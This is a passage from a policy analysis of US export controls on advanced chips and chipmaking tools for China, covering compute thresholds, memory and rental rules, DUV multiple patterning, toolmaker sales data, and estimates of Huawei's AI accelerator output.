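The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. An imaginary chip with a TPP of 6,400 on 800 square millimetres has a density of 8. If the designer cuts it into four, each piece has a TPP of 1,600 on 200 square millimetres. That is far below 4,800, but the density is still 8, so each piece needs a licence. If the designer cuts it into five, each piece has a TPP of 1,280 and falls outside the test. BIS left this gap open, presumably because every extra chip adds to the cost of packaging, wiring and power.

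| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Density | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Caught in October 2022? | Caught in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNISOC T820 | 8 (8-bit) | 64 | TPP too low to matter | – | No | No |
| Horizon Journey 5 | 128 (8-bit) | 1,024 | TPP too low to matter | – | No | No |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 (16-bit) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 (16-bit) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
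| Nvidia H100 | 989 (16-bit) | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 (16-bit) | about 15,800 | 19 | 400 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 (16-bit) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit within the new limits. Its TPP is 32 points short of the second tier's 2,400, and its density is too low for the other route into that tier. Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the chip the full 900 gigabytes a second. Neither TPP nor density measures memory, so Nvidia could also give it memory that reads at 4 terabytes a second, faster than the original H100's 3.35. When a language model writes text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The formula was therefore a reasonable guide to a chip's value for training, but a poor guide to its value for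 inference. The government stopped the H20 in April 2025 without changing the formula.

The January 2026 rule did take memory into account. It limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second, so this time BIS seems to have set the limits to fit chips already on the market.

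*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the policy change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Both figures fit a top chip with a TPP of about 56,000, compared first with the H20 and then with the H200. But the H200 is only loosely "uncontrolled", since every sale to China still needs a licence. A Chinese buyer would face the smaller gap if both governments let the chips through.

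The exemption for chips outside the data-centre market protects ordinary trade in gaming hardware, but it makes a chip's legal status depend partly on how its maker advertises it. A buyer can still put gaming cards in a server. The three million graphics cards that Chinese internet companies reportedly ordered from Nvidia probably fall under this exemption, and at that scale even weak chips provide a lot of computing power.

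### What a foundry has to check

Chip designers know their product's TPP, but a foundry that receives a design from a Chinese customer may not. In 2023 BIS told foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needs a licence. The A100, with 54 billion transistors, would have triggered this warning. Foundries could clear the warning by establishing what the chip actually was.

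BIS took a stricter approach in January 2025 with its foundry due diligence rule. A foundry has to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip until there is evidence that it isn't, unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The 4,800 limit has not changed, but a Chinese designer of phone chips now has to do more to show that its chip is not restricted, even if the chip scores 64.

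### The lines for factories

BIS could not use TPP to control chipmaking tools, because a factory makes many different chips. It defined advanced factories by three kinds of product instead:

- logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors
- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, where half-pitch means half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory
- NAND, the main type of flash memory, with 128 layers or more

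These limits affect much more than frontier AI. BIS can defend this breadth as unavoidable for logic chips, because the same factory can make both laptop processors and AI accelerators.

The memory thresholds are harder to explain as AI policy. By 2022, manufacturers were selling 128-layer flash and 18 nm DRAM for ordinary phones and computers. AI servers need much more of both than ordinary servers do, but a limit that also covers phone memory is a very broad way to restrict AI. According to Rhodium Group, Washington justified the restrictions by linking advanced memory to weapons of mass destruction. Rhodium expected Japan and the European partners to reject that argument, and the understanding reached in early 2023 concerned tools for advanced logic.

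The export controls were never purely about AI. They also restricted flash memory and DRAM, two large commodity businesses in which Chinese firms were gaining ground. This weakens the simplest version of the backfire argument, in which Washington blocked AI chips and left Chinese companies free to grow everywhere else. If the memory businesses kept growing, a gap in the rules cannot fully explain it.

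In December 2024 BIS replaced the half-pitch test for DRAM with measures of cell size and storage density. It also put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself under control, through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The control covers memory stacks whose bandwidth divided by area exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, moves up to 819 gigabytes a second and takes up roughly 120 square millimetres, which gives almost 7. Through the foreign direct product rule, the licence requirement also applies to stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea.

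This limit fits the AI aim much better than the one for flash, because few products other than AI accelerators use HBM. It makes it harder for a Chinese chipmaker to build its own accelerators, even if it can produce the processors. However, the control applied only to separate stacks, not to HBM already mounted beside a processor that Nvidia could lawfully sell, so China could still get HBM inside every H20 for another four months.

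### Listed companies and the firms they own

The control on finished AI chips is country-wide, so a seller needs a licence whichever Chinese company is buying. For most other goods, including most mature chips and tools, BIS relies on the Entity List, so whether a seller needs a licence depends largely on who the buyer is, which can be difficult to establish.

Until 2025, a listing applied only to the companies it named. A listed company's subsidiary was legally a separate buyer, and an exporter could usually sell to it as long as the goods did not go on to the parent. Chinese groups could therefore keep buying through subsidiaries that BIS had not listed. BIS had to find and list each one, and a group could register a new one within days.

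The affiliates rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, closed this gap by automatically extending the restrictions to any company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies. Their stakes are added together, so a supplier is covered if one listed firm owns 30% of it and another owns 25%. Exporters have to trace the ownership themselves because BIS doesn't publish a list of the affiliates.

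The rule applied across industries and to many kinds of goods, not specifically to AI, so it could reach deep into the trade in mature chips. It caught companies such as Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List. By changing a definition of ownership, BIS broadened its controls more than many changes to a technical limit would have.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS gave no reason based on security or the rule's effects, and had not yet considered the public comments on the original text. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension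 to the truce. China's commerce ministry made a matching concession on 9 November 2026, extending the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities by two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports.

For now, an unlisted subsidiary again counts as a separate buyer. But the rule could return in January, so a Chinese company deciding where to buy its tools can't count on this lasting. The suspension restores trade but does little to remove the fear of being cut off, which critics blame for the turn to domestic suppliers.

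### Computing power as a service

All these limits concern goods that cross a border, but a company can rent computing power instead of importing chips. BIS had long treated rental as outside its rules. In January 2009 it issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could generally rent one in Malaysia.

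BIS knew about the gap by October 2023, when its rule cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The rule extended the licence requirement to shipments to more countries, and to companies anywhere in the world with headquarters in China. This covered a Chinese company's own data centre in Singapore, but not one where it was only a customer. BIS asked cloud providers for comments on further rules, but did not act for three years.

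The November 2026 rule closes much of the gap. In its press release, BIS (2026) says the aim is to bring the treatment of remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The licence is still for sending chips to a data centre, not for renting them out, and is required once the centre supplies companies from China and other restricted countries with more than 12 million TPP in total.

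That is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), or 95 servers with eight chips each. If they ran at 40% of their peak speed for ninety days, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about a seventh of that total, and outside estimates for GPT-4 (2023) are roughly ten times the total. A Chinese company that stays under the limit can train a useful model within a few months, but with far less computing power than frontier developers use in 2026.

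Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together towards the limit if they are networked to share resources and balance their workloads as one unit, and separately if they are not. The rule therefore restricts training, which needs closely connected chips, more effectively than inference, where a company can answer each user's request at a different site. A Chinese AI company could in principle serve its customers from many small, separate data centres, each below 12 million.

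The rule also applies after the chips are first sold. If a data centre in Thailand buys accelerators for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if the chips are by then a small part of a foreign-made system. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of these older arrangements "contestable", which is understandable given the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

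The exemption for commercial recommender systems will probably be hard to police. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasons that software which picks products or videos does not pose the same security threat. But the same accelerators can train a recommender one week and a language model the next, and a company such as ByteDance trains both. A data-centre operator can measure how many chips a customer uses much more easily than it can tell what the chips are calculating. BIS tells operators to investigate who owns their customers, which helps identify the buyer but not how the buyer uses the chips.

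For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, BIS went back to controlling exports by destination, which can affect even a local customer with no known connection to China. BIS doesn't have to prove what a particular buyer intends, but the control burdens many honest buyers. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with consequences ranging from import restrictions to a lower status in the American control system. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

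The line has moved from the chip to the computing it provides. The new rule is still narrow in the items it covers, applying to advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them but not to mature chips or chipmaking tools. Its geographic reach is very broad, because a Brazilian or Malaysian company can need American permission to choose its customers. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objects to this "long-arm jurisdiction" and says the rule breaches understandings between the two governments. The suspension of the affiliates rule ends on 10 January, about five weeks before the deadline for existing data centres, so both will be up for negotiation if the two sides hold talks again this winter.

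## Checking whether tools sold for mature chips can make advanced ones

The controls on chipmaking tools depend on distinguishing factories that make advanced chips from those that don't, but both kinds use much of the same equipment. A factory that bought its machines to make 28 nm chips can also use many of them to make 7 nm chips, though more slowly and with more waste. The most important example is the immersion scanner, a DUV lithography machine with a thin layer of water between its lens and the wafer.

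### How one scanner prints two nodes

A scanner shines light through a mask, a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip, and its lens projects a reduced image onto the wafer. Light spreads when it passes through fine openings, so details that are too close together blur into each other. Engineers calculate the smallest detail a scanner can print with a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

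smallest detail = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The water raises it from 0.93 in the best dry machines to 1.35. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion scanners use 193 nm light, so their limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. In *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, a product page for one of its immersion scanners, ASML gives 38 nm and recommends the machine for "both advanced and mature" nodes.

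The 38 nm figure is the width of one line, which has a gap of the same width beside it. Engineers usually give the pitch, which is the line and the gap together, so a single exposure can print wires at a pitch as small as 76 nm. That is enough for a 28 nm chip, whose finest wires have a pitch of about 90 nm, according to a 2014 roadmap by van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, in *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond*. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* gives the pitches of TSMC's more advanced chips as 64 nm at the 16 nm node, 40 nm at 7 nm and 28 nm at 5 nm, all too fine for a single exposure.

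Chipmakers get around the limit with multiple patterning, which builds one dense pattern out of sparser ones. The simplest method splits the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, then prints and etches the remaining lines in the gaps. Each exposure only has to print lines at twice the final pitch. This works for almost any shape, and a fab can use three or four masks, but each new mask has to line up with the earlier ones.

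Another way to double the number of lines is to use deposition and etching. The scanner prints a row of temporary ridges, and a deposition tool covers them with a thin film. An etching tool then removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving a strip on each side of every ridge. The fab etches away the ridges, which leaves two strips for each original ridge, at half the pitch. Repeating the procedure gives four. The scanner doesn't have to position the strips, but they can only be long parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them into separate wires.

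| Node | Pitch of finest wires | Pitch to print with doubling | Pitch to print with quadrupling | What an immersion scanner needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 90 nm | – | – | One exposure |
| 16 nm | 64 nm | 128 nm | 256 nm | Doubling |
| 7 nm | 40 nm | 80 nm | 160 nm | Doubling, close to the limit |
| 5 nm | 28 nm | 56 nm (too fine) | 112 nm | Quadrupling |

Some parts of a 7 nm chip are finer than its wires, and SemiAnalysis reports that both TSMC and SMIC used quadrupling at that node. It also calculated that older dry scanners could print 7 nm wires by quadrupling, at a higher cost. To block every machine that could help make a 7 nm chip, a government would therefore have to restrict equipment much less advanced than immersion scanners, including equipment that makes chips for cars and household appliances.

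EUV machines make most of this work unnecessary. Their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the standard model prints lines 13 nm wide in one exposure, according to *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026). That is only just fine enough for the wires of TSMC's 5 nm chips.

### Time, alignment and yield

Multiple patterning takes a lot of scanner time. Van den Brink counted 6 lithography steps for a 28 nm chip, 34 for a 7 nm chip made entirely with immersion scanners, and 9 for a 7 nm chip made with EUV. Alignment checks rose from 7 for the 28 nm chip to about 60 for the immersion-only 7 nm chip. These counts evidently cover only the finest layers, since a whole chip needs dozens of exposures.

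They are also a forecast from a company that wanted to sell EUV machines. In eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*, van den Brink warned that some 7 nm layers might need as many as 13 passes without EUV. TSMC still reached mass production at 7 nm by 2018 using immersion alone. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a more recent comparison with a smaller difference, of about 19 multiple-patterning masks up to the second layer of wiring, against about 10 for a process that uses some EUV.

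Alignment error, which engineers call overlay, matters more as lines get closer together. For the NXT:1980Fi, ASML specifies an overlay of 2.5 nm between layers printed on different machines. An error of that size is 6% of the gap between the finest wires on a 28 nm chip, which is about 45 nm, and more than 12% of the 20 nm gap on a 7 nm chip. If the fab has split the wires between two masks, the error leaves each wire nearer to one neighbour than to the other, which changes how fast signals travel. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow* warned that splitting a layer among several masks can reduce both a chip's performance and the yield, the share of chips that work.

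Yield also falls because a longer process has more steps that can go wrong. Suppose each exposure, with the etching that follows it, leaves 99% of chips undamaged. After 6 such steps 94% of the chips still work, but after 34 only 71% do. The 99% is invented, and real defects are less regular, but a fab that wants the same yield from a longer process has to make fewer mistakes at each step.

The extra cost depends on how many exposures the fab has to add. An immersion scanner costs about €50 million and an EUV machine more than €300 million, so SemiWiki, a website for chip engineers, argues that two immersion exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure. At 7 nm, where many layers need more than two exposures, the Belgian research centre imec calculated that using EUV for some of the most difficult layers would cut the cost of a wafer by 20%. For SMIC's 5 nm process, the American Enterprise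 Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) cites an estimate that costs are 40 to 50% above TSMC's and yields are as low as 20%. If two fabs pay the same for each wafer but one has a yield of 20% and the other 80%, each working chip costs the first fab four times as much.

No ordinary foundry could compete with costs this high, but a Chinese foundry may not have to, because its customers can't order from TSMC and the government is willing to cover losses. The costs therefore limit how many advanced chips China makes but don't prevent it from making them.

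### A month's work for ninety scanners

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, most of them from the NXT:1980 series. ASML (2015) listed the speed of the first NXT:1980Di as 275 wafers an hour, which is 6,600 exposures a day if the machine runs nonstop. Scanners stop for maintenance and sometimes wait for wafers, so 5,000 a day is more realistic. That comes to 150,000 exposures a month for each machine, or 13.5 million a month for all 90.

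| | 28 nm | 7 nm, immersion only |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion exposures per wafer (van den Brink's counts) | 6 | 34 |
| Wafers a month from one scanner | 25,000 | about 4,400 |
| Wafers a month from 90 scanners | 2.25 million | about 400,000 |

Switching the scanners from 28 nm to 7 nm cuts their output by more than four-fifths, but the remaining output is still very large. The 7 nm figure may be too high, because a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps and some of the less demanding ones may also need an immersion scanner. Even if all 80 did, the fleet could print about 170,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis arrived at a roughly similar figure in 2023, when it estimated that SMIC could make well over 100,000 7 nm wafers a month with the DUV machines it already owned.

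Huawei's needs are small by comparison. The American Enterprise Institute puts Huawei's 2026 target at 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into its AI accelerators. About 60 of these very large dies fit on a wafer. If only one in five works, Huawei needs about 11,000 wafers a month, which three to six scanners could print. In practice a factory would want more machines than that, and SMIC also makes phone chips on the same process. Even so, the limit on Chinese AI chips has to be yield, other equipment or the supply of high-bandwidth memory, and is clearly not scanner time.

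This result supports both sides of the debate over the controls. China could not be using most of these scanners for AI chips, so the buyers who said they wanted them for mature production were mostly telling the truth. But a factory that diverted one scanner in twenty could supply a large AI chip programme, and the diversion would hardly show in the sales figures.

Estimates of the whole fleet vary. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024, while the American Enterprise Institute estimates that China has several hundred immersion machines. Either fleet would be large enough to make advanced chips.

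### Which other tools overlap

Etching, deposition, cleaning and measuring tools are at least as flexible as scanners. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that, according to people in the industry, fabs can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment when they move between nodes at 14 nm or above and nodes at 10 nm or below. Toolmakers design their machines to allow this reuse, which the industry calls "capex recycling", because it saves chipmakers a great deal of money.

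*Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party about toolmakers' sales to China, calls such equipment "node-agnostic". BIS lists these tools, including etchers, deposition tools and the older immersion scanners, but requires a licence only for sales to certain factories. Other Chinese buyers can order them without one.

Some equipment is needed only for advanced production. China has no EUV machines from ASML, and country-wide controls cover more than three dozen other such types of tool and component. In late 2023 the Dutch government stopped exports to China of ASML's three best immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. These have the same wavelength and aperture as the NXT:1980 series, so they cannot print finer lines in one exposure. They are better mainly because they align layers more accurately, which makes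 multiple patterning easier. In the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, Raaijmakers (2021) gives an overlay error of 1 nm for the NXT:2050i, against 3 nm for the first NXT machines in 2010. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* reports that Chinese engineers have been trying to get some of the same improvement by modifying older scanners with parts from the grey market.

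Many old factories use wafers 200 mm across, and chipmakers can't simply move the machines in them to an advanced line, which uses 300 mm wafers. A control meant only to prevent such reuse could exempt 200 mm equipment. This would spare many makers of power and analogue chips, but not the 28 nm fabs.

To switch to 7 nm, a 28 nm factory would need new masks and more deposition, etching and measurement tools for each scanner, because multiple patterning adds so many of those steps. Its engineers would also need months or years to raise the yield. An inspector could look for the change in the mix of equipment, which a sales contract for a single scanner would not show.

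Chinese-made scanners will raise the same problem. According to TrendForce, which cites the Financial Times, SMIC has been testing an immersion machine that the Chinese company Yuliangsheng built for 28 nm chips, and used multiple patterning to make 7 nm-class chips with it.

### The chip in Huawei's phone

Many American officials saw why this mattered in practice in August 2023. On the 29th, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a 5G phone whose main processor SMIC had made at 7 nm. The 2020 controls had been meant to keep SMIC from making chips at 10 nm or below, and the October 2022 controls to push Chinese factories back above 14 nm.

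The unexpected chip also performed well. It contained a type of processor core that Qualcomm had used in a 2022 phone chip, which Samsung made on a denser process. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* describes the two versions of the core as "effectively on par" in speed and power consumption. The chip was also a commercial product. Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new chip.

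SMIC had been selling simpler 7 nm chips for mining cryptocurrency since at least July 2022. It didn't need EUV machines to make them, and it had been able to buy almost everything else. CSIS traces much of the problem to the phrase "uniquely required" in the terms of SMIC's 2020 listing, since hardly any tool except an EUV machine is useful only for advanced chips. Suppliers truthfully told the Commerce Department that their machines also worked at 14 nm and above, and reviewers often approved the sales. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the department granted 188 licences allowing suppliers to sell SMIC nearly $42 billion of goods, though they may have delivered less.

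The phone is weaker evidence about the October 2022 rule. SMIC had been working on this version of its 7 nm process since at least early 2020, mostly with equipment it had bought before the rule, and Japan and the Netherlands brought in their own controls only in the summer of 2023. CSIS concluded that the controls had not fully achieved their aims. The phone's chip proved that SMIC could make 7 nm processors in quantity with DUV machines, but outsiders could not tell from it how many wafers SMIC had thrown away.

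Seven weeks after the launch, BIS announced its October 2023 revision, which added an American license requirement for exports of the NXT:1980Di to advanced Chinese factories. In *How the latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link*, Pan and Cao report that some analysts thought strict enforcement might even slow China's expansion in mature chips. But factories that said they made mature chips could still buy the NXT:1980 series, and Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

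### What five toolmakers sold

That figure comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which in October 2025 published the most detailed data available on these sales. The committee obtained the data from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together have 80 to 85% of the world market. The data cover the companies' financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. Because those years end in different months, the totals don't quite match calendar years.

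Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. This was 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue, up from about 25% two years earlier. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69% of the Chinese total. At ASML, China's share of the machines sold rose for every kind of DUV scanner:

| China's share of ASML's sales, by number of machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
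|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry scanners | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography systems | 29% | 44% | 59% |

By revenue, China's share of ASML's sales in 2024 was only 36%, because other customers bought the expensive EUV machines. Dry scanners are poorly suited to making advanced chips, so the rise in their share suggests that much of the spending was for mature production. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* reports that China's share of ASML's sales fell from 33% in 2025 to around 20% in 2026, and that most of the remaining demand is for "mainstream logic".

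The House Select Committee on the CCP also examined sales to restricted companies, which it defined as those on any of three US lists: BIS's Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment, and a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. Only the Entity List brings a licence requirement for exports, so some sales to "restricted" companies may not have needed permission. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to companies already on one of these lists fell by 56%, to $786 million. Such sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled in the same period, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively. Dutch and Japanese law allowed many sales that American law did not.

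Other sales moved from listed companies to ones that the US government had not yet listed. Lam Research's revenue from companies already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its revenue from all the companies that were on a list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The second group includes the first, so Lam's sales to companies that were unlisted when they bought must have grown from about $0.4 billion to more than $3 billion. The US government added three large customers of the five toolmakers, SwaySure, SiEn and Pengxinxu, to the Entity List only in December 2024. The committee links all three to Huawei.

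It says only that Lam "may have shifted" its sales. New factories buy most of their equipment at the start, so these companies might have ordered just as much if SMIC had never been listed. The effect on the controls is similar either way, because listing a company restricts that company while the equipment goes to another factory in the same country, possibly one with the same partners.

The committee did not look for illegal activity or accuse any of the five toolmakers of breaking American, Dutch or Japanese law. It suspects that some scanners bought for mature chips are used to make advanced ones, but it gives no count of diverted machines. Its data show who bought the machines but not which chips the machines make. It also reports that China's capacity for advanced logic had grown little since 2020, while its share of older chips was rising. This fits the scanner calculation, which implies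 that nearly all the machines are making mature chips. The committee still wanted country-wide controls on a much wider range of tools, arguing that nobody can rely on a buyer's stated purpose.

### Mature parts inside AI hardware

Mature and advanced production also overlap because AI accelerators contain parts made at mature nodes. One is the interposer, the silicon base that connects the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. It needs thousands of fine connections but no advanced transistors. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias carry signals and power through it, and tiny capacitors etched into the silicon keep the voltage steady when the processor suddenly draws more current. Liang (2026) says in *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging* that demand for these parts is creating a large new market for mature-node capacity. GF is GlobalFoundries, an American foundry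 that no longer tries to compete at the most advanced nodes.

Power chips are also made on mature nodes, because they have to handle large currents. A large accelerator uses hundreds of watts at roughly one volt, so the chips that convert the server's higher supply voltage have to handle several hundred amperes.

Growth in China's mature-chip industry can therefore support its AI industry even if no scanners are diverted to making advanced chips. A factory that uses old equipment to make interposers for Huawei meets none of BIS's tests for an advanced factory. The benefit is limited because an interposer is of little use without a processor and memory to put on it, and those are still the hardest parts for China to make.

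## Measuring the effect on China's AI computing power

The narrowest test of the controls is whether Chinese AI developers have less computing power than they would have otherwise. Measuring this requires counting the accelerators Chinese companies make, import, rent and smuggle, and converting them to a common unit, because chips differ greatly in speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, uses the H100-equivalent, the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main accelerator for 2026, is about half as fast by this measure.

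### What SMIC's wafers could yield

A rough estimate of a year's domestic supply takes one line of multiplication:

computing power = wafers per month × 12 × chips per wafer × yield × performance per chip

The result is an upper limit, because each chip also needs memory.

The number of wafers is the least certain input. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a Nikkei report that China was starting fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calls these figures conservative. Hua Hong adds little so far, but may reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Heise's *China's #2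 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

SMIC also makes phone processors on these lines, so only some of the wafers become accelerators. A third is a reasonable guess, which would give Huawei 15,000 of the 45,000 wafers made each month. That matches the allotment in TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a Chinese commentary from July 2026. The commentary gives few sources, however, and its percentages are inconsistent. It gives Huawei's share as 43% of a line that makes 70,000 wafers, but 15,000 would be only 21%.

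Each Ascend 950 contains two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres, and about 140 such dies fit on a wafer. Its predecessor, the 910C, had two dies of about 665. Size matters because defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one. The usual formula is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of the 137-square-millimetre dies made for a Huawei phone work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. The formula gives yields of 35% for the Ascend 950's dies and 18% for the 910C's. At those yields, a wafer produces about 49 good dies for the 950 but only 14 for the 910C.

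At these yields, a wafer of 950s provides about twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs. Because wafers are scarce, this may explain why Huawei's new chip, the 950, is less powerful than its old one, the 910C. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the weaker chip as a sign of trouble at SMIC.

Epoch assumes that 80% of chips then survive packaging. The middle case below uses 15,000 wafers a month, or 180,000 a year, and each wafer yields about 20 finished chips. The low case uses the 20% yield that the American Enterprise Institute cites for SMIC's 5 nm process, and the high case uses the 50% that TMTPost gives for 2025.

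| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced wafers a month | 20,000 | 45,000 | 60,000 |
| Wafers a month for Ascend chips (one third) | 6,700 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of dies that work | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Finished chips a year | 0.9 million | 3.5 million | 6.7 million |
| H100-equivalents a year | 0.45 million | 1.8 million | 3.4 million |

Epoch estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Even if Huawei can find memory for every chip, its output would provide 8% of that computing power in the middle case and 15% in the high case.

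### The memory ceiling

Huawei almost certainly can't make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it needs. HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory because the manufacturer has to thin the DRAM dies, stack them and connect them vertically, and a fault in one layer can ruin the stack. Until now Huawei has relied mostly on South Korean HBM.

Much of that supply came from shipments in December 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December but gave companies until the end of the month to comply, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. A 910C takes eight stacks, so this was enough for up to 875,000 chips, slightly more than the 805,000 Ascends of all types that the same report expected Huawei to ship in 2025. China's whole stockpile came to about 13 million stacks, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

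Huawei's main Chinese source of HBM is CXMT, which is only starting to make it. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so much of the increase will reach accelerators only in 2027. Epoch calculates that CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, can supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend 950s.

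Even that may be too high. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could finish about 7% of the chips in the middle case. It has avoided part of this limit by making a version of the chip without HBM, the 950PR, which probably uses a cheaper kind of memory similar to that in phones. The 950PR's memory reads 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, the version with HBM. Slower memory matters less in the first stage of inference, when a language model processes the whole question at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. Memory speed becomes the main limit only in the second stage, when the model writes the answer. Huawei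 designed the 950PR for the first stage and can save its scarce HBM for chips that handle the second.

Epoch's median estimate for 2026 combines these sources:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
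| Ascend 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Huawei produces less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch's uncertainty range. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, attribute the gap to Huawei making a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the performance.

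Real performance is probably worse than these figures imply. McGuire reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found Huawei's 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. Epoch's method rates it at almost 80%. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips spend more time idle.

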